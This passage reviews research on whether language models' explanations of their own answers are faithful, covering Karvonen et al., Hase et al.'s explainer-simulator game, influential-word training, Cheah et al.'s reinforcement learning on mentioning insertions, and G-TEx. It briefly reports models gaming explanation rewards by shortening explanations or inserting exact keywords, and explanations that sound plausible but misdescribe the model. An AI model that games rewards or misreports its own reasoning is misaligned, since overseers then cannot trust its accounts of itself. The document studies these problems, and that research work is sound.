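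Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations. An AI agent looked for the cause of each behaviour by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrongly stated that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the highest value is 11. The agent traced the mistake to the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

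The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and observers judged which were true. Even explanations from models trained to explain such behaviour misled the stronger observers.

The positive and negative results can both hold because the studies looked at different cases. In a question about heart disease, the facts that make a good argument, such as age and chest pain, are probably also the ones that drive the model's answer, so a plausible explanation is also fairly accurate. But when the names of a function's parameters drive the model's answer about its output, an explanation that sounds like a good argument will miss the real cause, because nobody would cite those names as evidence. The same problem arises with planted hints, because "my teacher believes the answer is A" is a poor argument for A.

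The evidence is also mixed on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well as the other model predicted its own. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found may not extend far beyond their test, though this result doesn't refute it, since the task was different and both models were small.

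### What could replace human explanations in training?

To teach a model to report its own reasons, researchers need a training target other than human explanations. They have rewarded explanations that help an observer, or trained models to mention parts of the input that changed the answer.

Hase and colleagues tried rewarding helpful explanations in 2020 with a game between two T5 models. One model predicted a label and explained it, and the other, the simulator, tried to guess that label. The explainer could have won by just stating its label, so the reward also included a penalty for label leakage:

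reward = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

Here p is the probability that the simulator gives to the explainer's label ŷ, x is the input, e is the explanation and α balances the two terms. The researchers tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and a gradient method based on the same two probabilities. Both methods still used human explanations in training.

The gains were small. With the gradient method, LAS (the leakage-adjusted score) rose in three of four comparisons, but only one change was statistically significant, from −15.83 to −10.08 on SNLI. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and in one case LAS fell from −1.31 to −9.15. The researchers trained and tested on the same task each time, so the results give no evidence that the gains transfer to other tasks. The simulator also predicted only the label being explained, so the game, like LAS, could not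 detect explanations that were plausible but misdescribed the model.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a reward that could catch more of these false explanations by measuring how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. One example explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a bad policy, but an accurate explanation of it would show users when the model was likely to refuse too much or too little.

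#### Training on the most influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization* found its training target by experiment. The researchers hid one word of the input at a time and measured how much less probable the model's own answer became:

influence of word w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w hidden)

Two sizes of Tulu-2 were trained to explain answers in three styles: naming the word with the most influence, rewriting the input with that word hidden, and replacing the word so that the answer would change. All three styles are closer to highlights than to free text.

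An explanation passed the test if making the edit it indicated changed the model's answer. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. On the sentiment task, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing one. On SNLI, however, its pass rate for replacing a word fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

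Training a model in one style of explanation generally helped it with the others. Only training it to name a word helped consistently on new tasks, and the gains were modest. After training on sentiment, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics.

The training target and the test both depend on how the answer changes when a word is hidden or replaced, so a better score may reflect little more than training for the test. However, the model named different sorts of words on different tasks, such as "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" for news, which suggests it had not just memorised a list.

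The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy on the tasks themselves, but its table shows that the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name words. A model that is less confident in its answers may change them more easily, which would raise the pass rate without making the explanations better.

#### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

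Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models' free-text explanations. They inserted either a random word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning the insertion.

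The table gives the correlation between influence and mention for models trained on the same type of insertion. The models were trained on e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations, and the new datasets were ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
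| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains for random words mostly disappeared on new datasets. The gains for hints carried over fully for Qwen and partly for Llama, perhaps because the hints followed a few templates that a model could learn to recognise in any dataset.

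Little carried over from one type of insertion to the other. Models trained on random words did hardly better on hints than untrained ones. Training on hints raised Llama's score on random words from 0.048 to 0.178 but didn't help Qwen. (The paper's text describes the 0.178 as transfer from random words to hints, which contradicts its table.)

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still failed to mention the insertion's influence in their explanations.

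The researchers also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The explanations did not copy more of the prompt, but they became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, which leaves readers with less context. The researchers checked which insertions mattered before they trained the models, and did not repeat the check afterward. Training can change a model's answers, so part of the gain may come from answers that shifted to fit the results of that earlier check.

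One of the paper's examples shows how much the reward depends on wording. The premise was about a model posing as a soccer player. Inserting "smilingly" made the hypothesis "A model is smilingly doing a shoot" and changed Qwen's answer from yes to maybe. Before training, Qwen's explanation was that the premise didn't show whether she was smiling, which addresses the insertion but received no reward. After training on hints, its explanation was much the same but included the exact word "smilingly", and it received the reward.

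#### Guiding explanations with highlights

G-TEx, one of the methods in Sun's thesis, keeps human explanations as the training target but adds information about the model. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to predict only labels. They used its attention weights, which show how strongly it connects the words of an input, to pick the words that seemed to matter most. They then linked these words in a graph and added a network layer that passes information along the links. The model with this layer learned to produce both a label and a human-like explanation.

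The inserted-word test used random adjectives. With T5 on e-SNLI, the share of all examples that failed fell from 17.7% to between 10.1% and 11.1%, depending on the type of highlight. On ComVE, it fell from 69.0% to 57.5% with highlights of single words but rose to more than 76% with highlights of linked words or phrases. BART improved on both datasets with every type of highlight. These tests covered the tasks the models had been trained on, so they don't show whether the method works on new tasks.

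The method steers important input words into the explanation, and the inserted-word test measures whether such words appear there. A better score therefore doesn't show that the explanation correctly describes how those words affected the label. The highlights also describe the model before it learned to explain, and how it chooses labels may have changed since then.

#### Training on a wider range of behaviour

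Training on hints alone may make a method look more effective than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

The researchers built their own training data, which covered thousands of naturally occurring behaviours. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on planted hints and on conversations from a different source, neither of which was in the training data.

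Training the same models to write explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident but often wrong predictions about which specific edits would change the behaviour.

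Karvonen and colleagues gave observers three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved the observers' predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool describes the activity in ordinary sentences, and its output explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.
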